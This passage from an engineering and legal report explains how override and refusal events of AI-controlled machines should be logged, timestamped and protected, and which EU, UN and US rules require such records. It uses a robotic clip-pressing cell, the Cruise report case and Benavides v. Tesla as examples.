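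Gill-Lakhowal also distinguishes a fault or hazard from a withdrawal of permission, since a safe action can still be unauthorised. A supervisor might stop the policy at the end of a shift even though every press has been safe. If the log lists this as a safety stop, engineers will look for a fault that doesn't exist.

### One record from the clip cell

In this example, the limiter has refused a fourth press on an unseated clip:

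| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | Limiter blocked the policy (record 48,213, incident 611) |
| Time | 9 September 2026, 14:06:31.48 on the recorder's clock; 14:06:30.95 on the policy's computer |
| Command proposed | Press clip 7 at 120 N for 0.3 s |
| Command executed | None |
| Measured result | Arm retracted, motor current at idle, clip not seated |
| Count and threshold | 3 of 3 presses used on this clip |
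| Source of authority | Policy in control; limiter refused automatically |
| Stated reason | Repetition limit reached |
| Versions | Policy 5.2, limiter program 1.4, limit settings 9 |
| Repeats | 64 further refusals, the last at 14:08:39.48 |
| Outcome | Operator B removed a bent clip, seated a new one by hand and reset the limiter at 14:08:40; no injury |

The record needs separate fields for the proposed command, the executed command and the measured result because all three can differ. Here the policy proposed a press and the limiter stopped it. If the limiter had allowed the press but the power stage had failed, the executed command would be a press and the measured result would be no movement.

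Engineers need the version numbers to interpret the count. If the cap was ten last month and is three now, three presses reach the current limit but would have been well under the old one. A rise in refusals may simply result from a new policy.

The reason field should be read with some caution. When a limiter blocks a press, the reason recorded is a code that follows directly from the limiter's program. A worker, however, may write an explanation an hour later, so the record should show who wrote the reason and when. A learned policy doesn't produce a reason with each command, and the closest substitute is to keep the images and other inputs that led to the command.

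Gill-Lakhowal recommends recording how quickly a takeover or a withdrawal of permission reached the actuator. This requires logging both when the worker hit the button and when the motor stopped.

Standards bodies are working on broader logging requirements for AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard, groups events by purpose, such as analysing hazards or detecting substantial modifications to the system. According to VDE, a German engineering association, it also separates changes inside the system, such as sensor values, from changes outside it, such as a new user. A related international standard will provide a common information model, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Neither standard was final in June 2026, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). Under the European draft,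 which covers every sector, manufacturers would identify the events worth logging through risk management, so the clip cell's engineer would still have to decide to log the press count.

### Commands that software clips without a trace

Clipping, which reduces an excessive command to the permitted maximum, is also an automatic override.

Suppose a retrained policy proposes 180 newtons for each press, and the clip cell's lower-level controller cuts every command to 140. A log of only the executed commands would show a steady 140 newtons, so nobody would notice that the new policy was proposing more force than the old one, and they might find out only when someone raised or removed the cap. A log of only the proposed commands would show 180-newton presses that never happened, which could mislead an investigator about how hard the arm had pressed someone's hand.

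Storing both numbers is better, but someone still has to compare them. The controller should do this itself, opening an event when they differ by more than a small tolerance and closing it when they agree again. The event should store how long the difference lasted and how large it became. At 1,000 commands a second, clipping one 0.3-second press changes 300 commands, and an engineer needs one record of that rather than 300. The 64 further refusals in the example share a record for the same reason.

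### Capturing what happened before the trigger

An override usually follows from something that happened a few seconds earlier, so a recorder that starts only at the override will usually miss the cause. The UN rules on event data recorders for vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, use "capture" to mean holding data in temporary memory that the recorder keeps updating. The newest data replace the oldest, so the memory always contains the last few seconds.

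In the clip cell, the recorder could hold the last 20 seconds this way. After a trigger, such as a refusal, a stop button press or a remote login, it would record 10 more seconds, then copy all 30 to permanent storage and protect them from overwriting.

The arm's movements take up little space. If the arm has 7 joints, and the recorder stores 4 signals for each (the proposed command, the executed command, the position and the motor current) at 4 bytes per value, 1,000 times a second, the rate is

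7 × 4 × 4 × 1,000 = 112,000 bytes a second

or 112 kB/s. Thirty seconds come to about 3.4 MB. A full day comes to 9.7 GB, which fits on a cheap memory card, so the cell could keep its motion data continuously and wouldn't depend on a trigger.

The trigger is necessary because video takes up so much storage. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with camera images of 307,200 bytes each. At ten images a second, 30 seconds of video would take 92 MB, about 27 times as much as the motion data.

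Recorders for automated vehicles divide the data in a similar way. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* calls for a time-stamped entry whenever the system switches on, switches off or falls back to a safer mode, and for denser data around a trigger such as a collision. A proposed correction to the draft UN regulation on automated driving, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require images from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. In the clip cell, the first press starts 6 seconds before the refusal, so 7 seconds would only just include it.

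Temporary memory loses its contents when the power fails, and a power failure may be part of the accident. The recorder therefore needs its own small energy reserve and should treat a loss of power as a trigger. It should save the short event record first and the motion data second. At 10 MB a second, the 3.4 MB takes about a third of a second to write, so a capacitor that runs the recorder for one second would be enough. The recorder should write an end marker last so an investigator can recognise an incomplete record.

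A copy of the override record on another machine protects the record if the cell is damaged. This problem is harder for vehicle regulators. A Dutch proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs calls for work on making data survive a fire after a crash and on more sensitive triggers.

The recorder also has to distinguish a reading of zero from no reading. In the clip cell, a force of 0 newtons could mean that the arm touched nothing or that a cable had come loose. The UN rules for event recorders require the recorder to store when a sensor has failed.

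A company could allow the policy to run only if the recorder is working. According to a copy on Lexploria, the UN regulation on automated lane keeping lets drivers activate the system only if its data recorder is operational. In the clip cell, this check should happen before a shift starts, because the arm must still be able to retreat if the recorder fails while the arm is pressing.

### Clocks that reverse the order of events

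The policy's computer and the safety controller have separate clocks, which drift. A quartz clock that is off by 20 parts per million gains or loses 1.7 seconds a day, so it can be half a second wrong after seven hours, within a single shift.

Suppose a worker hits the stop button at 10:00:04.0 by the safety controller's clock. The stop circuit is faulty, and the arm presses once more 0.3 seconds later. The clock on the policy's computer is half a second behind the safety controller's, so it logs this press at 10:00:03.8. When an engineer merges the two logs, the press appears to come before the stop, so the button seems to have worked and nobody repairs the circuit.

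If the clocks could be wrong by up to *ε*₁ and *ε*₂, the recorded times *t*₁ and *t*₂ establish the order of two events only when

|*t*₁ − *t*₂| > *ε*₁ + *ε*₂

If the clocks drift by 20 parts per million, synchronising them every hour would limit the drift to 0.07 seconds per clock, so the order would be reliable for events more than about 0.14 seconds apart. Engineers can avoid most of the problem by having one recorder receive every signal, number the records as they arrive and stamp them all with its own clock. Messages sent over a network can still arrive late, so the sender's time remains worth keeping. The recorder should also log every clock correction, or a jump in the times will look like missing data.

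### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots should have the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, which they called an ethical black box. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) discussed the idea but left open which data the recorder should store, how often, and for how long, and how it would protect people's privacy. Winfield and Jirotka's project built versions for two small robots, the e-puck and the MIRO, according to Robohub's *a draft open standard for an ethical black box*, then published a draft standard in 2022.

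The draft by Winfield and colleagues has fields for each actuator's commanded and actual values, a decision code with an optional reason, and commands from the user. The recorder stores the robot's time alongside its own. Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. A strict reading of this rule would exclude the lane-keeping regulation's check that the recorder is working, since the recorder has to send a signal back. An exception for that check seems reasonable before a robot starts moving.

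The draft would need changes before the clip cell could use it. The actuator fields are optional, and there is no field for a press count or for which command source was in control, although manufacturers can add their own. The suggested default is to record movements every 2 seconds, and the trapped hand receives a 0.3-second press at the same interval. If the two intervals matched exactly, the recording would catch either every press or none, with an 85% chance of catching none. Logging each press as a separate event would solve this.

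When its storage is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest records, whatever they contain. At the draft's suggested rates for movements and images, a recorder with room for 400 records would start overwriting after about 11 minutes, possibly before anyone had looked at the jam.

An apparent error in the draft's sample log also shows why records need numbers. A user sends "Halt" at 08:40:27.1. A later "Run" command has the same timestamp, probably because of a copying mistake, even though it sits between entries from 08:40:38 and 08:40:40. If the log were sorted by time, the two commands would appear simultaneous. Only their numbered positions show that "Run" came 11 to 13 seconds after "Halt".

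In February 2024 the RoboTIPS team tested a recorder in a mock accident with a powered exoskeleton, the third in a series of simulations (University of Oxford, *Successful accident investigation for RoboTIPS project*, 2024). *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes how volunteers acted out a scuffle between two warehouse workers, after which the one wearing the exoskeleton fell and dropped a box on his face. The recorder sent 12 values a second to a separate laptop. Two volunteer investigators, who knew only what type of robot was involved, then interviewed the witnesses and examined the data.

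Every recorded value had dropped to zero at the time of the fall, and the investigators correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were less sure whether its wearer had pushed his colleague during the scuffle. The data showed no arm movement by the exoskeleton, which suggested that he hadn't, but a fault that day had kept the muscle-sensor readings out of the log.

The trial is good evidence that a simple recorder can settle an obvious question that witnesses can't. It tells us less about override records, because the people who proposed the recorder staged the accident, a total loss of power is unusually easy to spot, and no second source of commands competed with the wearer. In a more relevant trial, a limiter, a worker and a remote operator would all command one arm within a few seconds, and investigators would have to work out what each one did.

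### Showing that nobody has altered the log

The ethical black box draft gives each record a checksum, a short number calculated from the record's contents. A checksum can reveal accidental damage but not deliberate edits, because anyone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum.

A hash chain makes editing harder by linking each entry to all the earlier ones:

*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁* ‖ *eᵢ*)

Here *eᵢ* is the *i*-th entry, ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and *H* is a cryptographic hash function. It turns data of any length into a short value, typically 32 bytes, and nobody can feasibly find different data with the same value. If someone changes entry 200 from "3 of 3 presses" to "2 of 3", recomputing the hashes gives values that differ from the recorded ones from *h*₂₀₀ onward.

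Someone who controls the whole file can still recalculate every value from entry 200 onwards and produce a consistent chain. Deleting the end of the log is even easier, because if someone removes the last five of 500 entries, the remaining 495 still match. Another party that holds *h*₅₀₀ can detect either change. The clip cell could send its latest value to an outside party every hour and after every lockout, so that only entries added since the last message could be changed or deleted without detection.

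A secret key gives some protection between those messages. *Accountability of Things* (2023) describes a scheme by Schneier and Kelsey in which the device uses a key, shared with a trusted checker, to calculate an authentication code for each entry. The device then derives a new key and overwrites the old one, so an intruder who steals the current key can't forge codes for earlier entries.

Keys don't protect a log from an owner who has a motive to alter it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) makes this criticism of cloud logs whose integrity depends on trusting the company that runs the service. After an injury in the clip cell, the factory would be a party to the dispute. It could keep two versions of the log, one for the regulator and one for the injured worker's lawyer. *NovaFabric* (2026) adopts a defence against this in which several independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before anyone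 accepts it. For a factory, the witnesses might be its insurer, the machine's manufacturer and a trade union.

Proving that an entry belongs to a simple chain of hashes requires all the hashes that lead to it, which take up 32 MB for the millionth entry. A tree of hashes reduces the proof to about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

None of these methods can correct an entry that was wrong or incomplete when it was written. The Lion Air captain left the runaway stabilizer out of the maintenance log, and a hash chain would have preserved that omission. If the clip cell's force sensor is stuck at zero, the chain shows only that nobody changed the zeros after they were recorded.

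### The workers in the record

Override records also document people at work. They show who pressed the stop button, how long someone took to clear a jam and, if there is video, the person doing it. Mondaq's *When AI Gets A Body*, a legal commentary, lists workplace surveillance among the issues that sensor data from AI-controlled machines can raise. The ethical black box draft has optional fields for camera images and sound clips, and a microphone in a factory would pick up conversations unrelated to the robot.

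A record can also protect a worker. In the mock accident, a colleague accused the exoskeleton's wearer of pushing him, and the data tended to support the wearer. The missing muscle readings might have resolved the dispute, but such readings are sensitive because they continuously measure a person's body.

Companies can use the same data to learn from an accident or to assign blame for it. *AUDITA* (2026), which calls its record a successor to the ethical black box, is designed for both purposes. Using one record for both is efficient for investigators but risky in the clip cell, because a worker who expects every stop to count against them may hesitate before pressing the button. A company that wants workers to stop the arm early should agree not to use override records to measure productivity or to discipline anyone for stopping it.

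Much of the intrusion can be avoided by logging a consistent code for each operator, such as "Operator B", instead of a name. An engineer can still see whether the same operator reset the limiter twice. The factory can keep the list of names separately and open it only after an injury or a suspected bypass. Codes give limited protection on a two-person shift, where anyone with the rota can work out who Operator B was, so access to the log has to be restricted too. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* describes similar expectations for automated vehicles, whose recorders should give authorised parties access and protect personal data.

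Video is harder to make anonymous, but a camera aimed at the clip and the space behind the panel would record hands rather than faces, and the recording doesn't need sound. This view would also be more useful than one of the whole cell, since the question after an injury is whether a hand was at the clip or behind the panel.

A company can store video outside the log and put only the video's hash in the log entry. It can then delete the video when the law or an agreement with its workers requires it, without breaking the hash chain. This method is less safe for a staff number, because someone could hash every possible number until one matched. The company can prevent this by adding a long random value to the number before hashing, and deleting that value along with the number.

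## Laws that require override records

No law requires a full override record like the one from the clip cell. European machinery law will soon require parts of it, and vehicle law already requires other parts.

### Three recording duties for machines

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, with no transition period, according to *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Gowling WLG. The regulation's Annex III bans changes to safety settings that could create a hazard and imposes three record-keeping duties.

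Section 1.1.9 requires a machine to collect evidence when someone intervenes in its software or changes the software's configuration, legitimately or not. It doesn't set a period for keeping this evidence or name anyone who may read it.

Section 1.2.1 requires a tracing log of "the data generated in relation to an intervention" and of the safety software versions uploaded after the machine goes on sale. The log must run for five years after each upload. The section also requires machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy to record data on how their software-based safety systems make safety-related decisions, and to keep the data for one year.

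"Intervention" here more likely means accessing the software than taking control from the policy, because the five years are counted from an upload. EN 50742, the European standard being written to support both sections, also deals with protection against corruption. On that reading, the log must record that a technician raised the clip cell's cap from three to ten, but it can omit a worker's takeover or a remote operator's session. It could probably also omit a jumper wire placed across the limiter's relay, because the wire changes neither the software nor its configuration.

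Read literally, the five-year period also allows the log to end oddly soon after tampering. If the manufacturer uploads a new limiter program in March 2027 and someone tampers with it in January 2032, the log can end two months later.

The limiter's refusals could come under the one-year rule. A limiter that runs as a program in the safety controller is a software-based safety system, and refusing a fourth press is a safety-related decision. But the rule applies only if the cell counts as self-evolving, a term missing from the regulation's main list of definitions. A cell whose policy keeps learning on the factory floor surely qualifies, but one whose policy the manufacturer retrains elsewhere and uploads every few months may not. A guide to the regulation that is being drafted for the Commission will cover AI but will not be binding, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's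 *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026).

### What an injured worker can obtain

Both duties in section 1.2.1 exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine, after a competent national authority makes a reasoned request. They don't give injured workers, safety representatives or insurers' investigators a right to the data. It is uncertain whether even a labour inspector can request it, because the main definitions cover market surveillance authorities, which police products, but don't explain which other bodies count as competent.

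The word "exclusively" may limit only the manufacturer's duty, so that it has to record no more than an authority needs, but the factory can still use the data to investigate an accident. It may instead limit the use of the data, and a manufacturer could then cite it to refuse a request from a worker's lawyer. The first reading is more sensible, because the second would stop a factory from using the data to learn from its own accidents.

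Workers can also seek evidence under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone with a plausible claim can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, and the court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply. Data protection law also lets people request data about themselves, but if a worker's hand is trapped behind a panel, the records may not name the worker.

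These routes are of little use once the data are gone. If the clip cell crushes a worker's hand in June 2027, the one-year rule lets the company delete the limiter's decision data in June 2028, but the worker generally has three years to bring a claim, until June 2030. The company could therefore follow the recording rule and still delete the best evidence of what its limiter did before the worker files a claim.

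An accident should therefore suspend deletion. Keeping a short record of every press for three years would also take only about 1.1 GB of storage, at 100 bytes a press and 10,000 presses a day.

The restriction also matters for accident statistics. When the expert group discussed a study of machinery accidents in April 2026, industry representatives and member states agreed that it was important to find out whether the machine itself was at fault. Override records would help establish this, but the regulation doesn't provide for sharing them with the people who compile the statistics.

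### The request for a delay

Several manufacturers' associations asked the Commission to postpone section 1.1.9 and the tracing log until 11 December 2027, when the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected products, begin to apply. *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), published by the machine-tool makers' association CECIMO, argues that the supporting standards will come too late and that manufacturers might have to go through compliance twice.

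The associations put the cost at more than a million euros per platform architecture, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. That estimate comes from the industry that would pay, and it covers all the cybersecurity requirements, so it is weak evidence of what logging alone would cost. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) had opposed an earlier version of the request, arguing that companies that had done nothing since the requirements were announced would not use the extra time either.

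In April 2026 the European Commission said it expected no delay. The standards bodies were aiming to publish EN 50742 in October 2026, which would give manufacturers about three months to apply it.

### The 2026 amendment

Machines that use AI for safety were also due to come under the EU AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), in force since 27 July 2026, moves machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, so these requirements no longer apply to machines directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, a form of secondary law that the European Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

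Three of the AI Act articles that the delegated acts must reflect relate directly to override records. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life, including events that help to identify risks or monitor the system after sale. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system, including by overriding its output and stopping it. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. The acts must also reflect the articles on quality management (17), monitoring after sale (72) and reporting serious incidents (73).

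Article 12 doesn't expressly require a log entry each time someone uses the powers in Article 14. It requires one only if the provider concludes that the override helps to identify a risk, which it often does. Identifying risks is a broader purpose than proving conformity, so carrying Article 12 over faithfully would make machine logs more useful. However, the delegated acts should keep the Machinery Regulation's one-year period rather than adopt the shorter six-month one.

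The list of articles to be transferred leaves out Article 26, which puts duties on the company that uses a high-risk system. The article requires the company to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using the system at work. In a factory, the recorder usually belongs to the company using the machine, so a duty on the manufacturer alone may not cover the data.

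The main argument for the amendment is that it avoids duplication. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that a manufacturer should in principle need one conformity assessment instead of two. A government note published by the Northern Ireland Assembly reports that industry has welcomed the change because it simplifies compliance.

In Social Europe, ETUC objects to the amendment with the example of a forklift that has AI-controlled emergency braking. The system fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes, and the driver brakes just in time. Neither the driver nor a safety representative has a record that shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. ETUC argues that the amendment leaves machinery without equivalent AI rules until the delegated acts are in place. Until then, manufacturers may rely on standards written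 for the AI Act, but ETUC points out that a standard can only explain how to meet a legal requirement, not create one.

However, leaving machinery under the AI Act would not have produced a log any sooner, because the same amendment postponed the high-risk rules for AI in products until 2 August 2028. ETUC also writes that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations, but this overlooks the one-year record of safety decisions. Article 19 would not have given the forklift driver a right to read the log either.

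A late or incomplete transfer is a more serious risk. Under the old arrangement, the AI Act's rules would have applied to machines automatically from their start date. If the Commission now misses its deadline, nothing will replace those rules.

The new requirements may not apply to the clip cell. The amendment's recitals exclude AI intended solely for automation from the definition of a safety component, and the policy's purpose is to press clips. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* says that AI whose failure could endanger health and safety still counts, which would include the policy. But AI built into a machine is high-risk only if the law also requires third-party assessment. According to Gowling WLG, the new machine-learning categories that require this assessment cover learning systems that ensure a safety function. In the clip cell, an ordinary counter performs the safety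 function. Separating the learned part from that function is good design, but it probably also means that the stricter logging rules don't apply to the cell.

### Records of who was driving

Vehicle rules come closer to requiring a record of who was in control. In the United States, Part 563 of the federal vehicle regulations sets out what an event data recorder must store, although it doesn't require carmakers to install one. The recorder keeps data such as the car's speed and whether the driver pressed the brake pedal during the 5 seconds before a crash. A 2024 amendment lengthens this to 20 seconds for later models. The required data don't show whether an automated system was steering. Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belong to the car's owner or lessee, and others can access them only with consent, with a court's authorisation or under another exception, such as one for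 federal safety investigations.

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a recorder that shows whether the driver or the system was driving. Besides the on and off entries described earlier, the recorder distinguishes takeovers by steering from those by braking or accelerating. It also logs when the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input, so it covers overrides by both the driver and the system. This is the closest legal equivalent to the "source of authority" field in the clip cell's record.

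An order from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a crash still counts if the system handed control back just beforehand. Under the June 2025 version of the order, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes. They don't have to report an override that prevents a crash.

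California requires automated vehicles to store sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, and the data must be preserved for three years. Its testing rules also required companies to report every disengagement, meaning a switch out of automated mode because of a failure or for safety. The annual reports gave the cause of each switch and who or what initiated it. The state published these reports, including cases that ended safely. In April 2025 the state's motor vehicle department proposed replacing these reports with reports on other events, such as system failures, so the older rule may no longer apply.

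| Rule | What the record covers | Kept for | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU machinery, 1.1.9 | Interventions in software, changes to its configuration | Not stated | Not stated |
| EU machinery, 1.2.1, tracing log | Interventions and safety software versions | Five years after upload | An authority, on reasoned request |
| EU machinery, 1.2.1, self-evolving machines | Decisions of software-based safety systems | One year | An authority, on reasoned request |
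| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 (for machines, only through the delegated acts) | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | At least six months | The provider, and an authority on reasoned request |
| US event data recorders | Speed, braking and other data before a crash | No fixed period, but locked after an airbag deploys | Owner or lessee; others with consent, court authorisation or an exception |
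| UN Regulation No. 157 | System on or off, takeovers, suppressed driver input | No fixed period; the oldest entries go first | Depends on national law |
| US crash reporting, June 2025 version | Crashes within 30 seconds of automated driving | A reporting deadline, not a storage period | NHTSA, and the public with some details removed |
| California collision data | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision | Three years | Not stated in the statute |
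| California disengagement reports, before the 2025 proposal | Switches out of automated mode during testing | Annual report | The public |

### Repeated actions

None of the rules in the table specifically requires a count of repeated forceful actions. The Machinery Regulation does require the Commission to consider how often and for how long people are exposed to the hazard when it decides which categories of machine need stricter assessment. This applies to whole categories and doesn't require any individual machine to count its actions.

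Some of these records would still let an investigator work out a count. The UN recorder's timed entries, for example, would show if a driver had taken over six times in ten minutes. A recorder that kept only the last 5 seconds would be much less useful in the clip cell, because it would hold two or three of the 30 presses made in a minute.

The manufacturer's choices determine what the EU's one-year record would show. In the earlier example, the limiter refused 65 requests on one clip. An authority can see that the policy was stuck if the manufacturer logs each refusal or keeps a running total, but not if it logs only that the limiter locked. A cell with no limiter makes no decision about repetition, so after 30 presses on a hand, its record might be empty or contain 30 entries confirming that the force was within the limit.

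The Commission could require such a count in the delegated acts, at least for high-risk systems, but the AI Act articles it has to reflect don't oblige it to.

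## How far override records can be trusted

A law that requires a company to record overrides doesn't guarantee that the records will be accurate or complete, as the Lion Air captain's log entry showed. Records can go wrong in five main ways, and those written by people tend to go wrong in different ways from those made automatically.

| Error | Example in the clip cell | More prone to it |
|---|---|---|
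| Event not recorded | A worker pushes the arm aside and tells nobody | People, unless the recorder has no sensor for the event |
| Recorded late | A worker writes up a stop at the end of the shift | People |
| Wrong party named | The log credits the limiter with a stop that a worker made | Both |
| False or default reason | A worker picks the first reason on the menu | People |
| Record withheld | The factory can't find the file, or won't hand it over | People, who control both kinds of record |

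A tired worker may forget to log one stop and remember the next, but an automatic recorder tends to make the same error every time. If it isn't connected to the circuit where technicians fit jumper wires, it will miss every bypass, and its records will look reassuring even after a year of bypasses.

### Events that never reach the record

Researchers have studied California's disengagement reports closely, partly because they are easy to obtain. A test driver's takeover counts as a disengagement if safe operation required "immediate manual control". *Mutual Benefit* (2024) points out that the rule defines neither "immediate" nor "safe operation". One company may therefore count an early takeover prompted by a wobbling cyclist ahead as a disengagement, while another may not.

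According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), some manufacturers have used this freedom to leave out manual disengagements that they consider unnecessary. Suppose two companies each drive a million miles and have 40 automatic and 80 manual disengagements. If one reports all 120 and the other leaves out 60 manual ones as unnecessary, the second appears twice as good. The lowest rate that any manufacturer reported for 2019 was 76 per million miles, or about one every 13,000 miles. At rates that low, leaving out a few dozen events could change the ranking.

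The reports also lack the context needed for a fair comparison. They don't record the type of road, and they left out driving in other states, on private roads and in simulation. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (2020) argues that it is often impossible to compare the safety of two systems without times and places, and proposes mapping each intervention. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that California's motor vehicle department never intended such a comparison. The department describes the reports as records of each company's testing.

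Better recording can make a company look worse. Lin and colleagues note that some companies can find out more than others about the crashes they must report to NHTSA. A company whose cars send back data after every bump will learn of minor crashes that another company never hears about. NHTSA may also receive several reports of the same crash, so a simple count of reports can be too high as well as too low.

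Hospitals have many more automatic override records. A smart infusion pump compares the dose a nurse enters with the limits stored for that drug. The nurse can override a soft limit but not a hard one. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* examined pump records of more than 370,000 infusion starts in a neonatal intensive care unit between 2014 and 2016. The pumps blocked 160 attempts to exceed a hard limit, and staff overrode 79% of the alerts about soft maximums.

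The pumps can record these events reliably because they check each dose themselves. But if a nurse runs an infusion without the drug library, the pump has no limit to compare the dose with, so it raises no alert and logs no override. In a study summarised in *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System*, six intensive care units with real-time reporting used the library every time, while other departments bypassed it 34% of the time. A ward may therefore log few overrides because its staff skipped the check, just as a limiter in the clip cell stops reporting refusals when it is bypassed.

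These figures come from the pumps' own data, so they exclude anything the pumps missed. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* draws on 13.7 million infusion records from 90 institutions, but any event the pumps have no way to detect will be absent from all of them. Finding such events requires a second source, such as an observer at the bedside who writes down what happens without looking at the log.

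### Late entries and the wrong name

Automatic records have the advantage of being made at the time of the event. *Twelve-Month Review of Infusion Pump Near-Miss Medication and Dose Selection Errors* used logs from 2,044 pumps at a hospital in Riyadh, which automatically timestamped every cancelled infusion, limit breach and response to an alert. By contrast, *Mutual Benefit* describes a Swedish scheme in which companies testing automated vehicles have a year to report an incident and choose which data to include. Someone who explains an override months later already knows how it turned out, which can bias the explanation.

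Both people and automatic recorders can misidentify who acted, and it's harder to say which are worse at this. A worker can usually remember pressing the stop button but may not know that the limiter had already blocked the machine's press. An automatic recorder can establish which signal arrived first, subject to the clock errors described earlier, but it identifies people only by their controls or logins. If a remote operator leaves a session open and a colleague takes over, the colleague's actions will be logged under the operator's name.

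A change in settings can also move events from one column to another. Suppose a company makes its automated car quicker to disengage when it is unsure what to do. The car will hand over control in situations where the driver used to take it, so manual disengagements fall and automatic ones rise, even though the car drives no better or worse between disengagements. In the clip cell, lowering the cap from three presses to two would replace some of the workers' stops with refusals by the limiter.

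### Reasons chosen from a menu

A recorder can detect that a worker stopped the arm, but only the worker can explain why, so companies ask for the reason and some require an answer. *Developing IncidentUI* (2023) describes how Nvidia's test cars can't return to autonomous mode after a disengagement until someone has completed a survey on the reasons for it, which in effect makes the survey a re-arm condition.

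This should nearly eliminate blank entries, but it doesn't ensure that the answers are true. People who want to get moving again have a strong reason to choose the quickest answer. In the clip cell, if "crooked clip" is first on the menu, people will probably select it often, even when something else went wrong.

An engineer can check whether a reason's position in the menu affects how often workers choose it by changing the menu order on half the screens. If workers choose "crooked clip" for 60% of stops when it comes first and 35% when it comes last, its position explains a large part of the answers. The engineer can also compare the reasons with other data. A "crooked clip" entry is doubtful if the sensor shows the clip was already seated.

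Even an honest reason doesn't show that the override was right. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review of prescribing warnings that doctors override, treats the doctors' reasons and the appropriateness of their decisions as separate questions. How carefully a doctor explains an override doesn't show whether the decision was good.

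### When the record exists but the account is wrong

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It didn't detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet (6 metres).

The next morning Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA on a video call and did not mention the dragging. They tried to show a video that included it, but that part failed to play. Cruise's written report that afternoon also left out the dragging, though it was supposed to cover events after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but didn't correct its account in a second report ten days after the crash. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal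 Investigation* that the company had accepted responsibility for the false record and would pay a $500,000 criminal fine. NHTSA had separately fined it $1.5 million, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

The automatic record in this case was good, and the regulator had it within a day, but the summary that people wrote was false. A researcher who used only the written reports would not have known that the car moved again after it stopped. Anyone who audits the clip cell should therefore compare a sample of written accounts with the raw data, including the seconds after the machine first stopped.

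### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

In a second case, the people who needed the automatic record could not use it until years after it was made. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and looked away to find it, and the car hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the parked vehicle.

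The car compiled a "snapshot" of its camera and system data and sent it to Tesla within moments. Tesla's system confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. But when the plaintiffs asked for the data in 2023, Tesla told them it had never received the complete snapshot. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) records Tesla's explanation that it had searched its index for the ID numbers of the car's computer and the trip, and found neither.

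The plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol in August 2024. Their experts recovered the snapshot from one computer, along with evidence that Tesla had received it. Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along.

The two sides disagree about why it took so long. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and trying to delete it. According to Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, an engineer and manager on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that the failure was intentional, but ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering the data.

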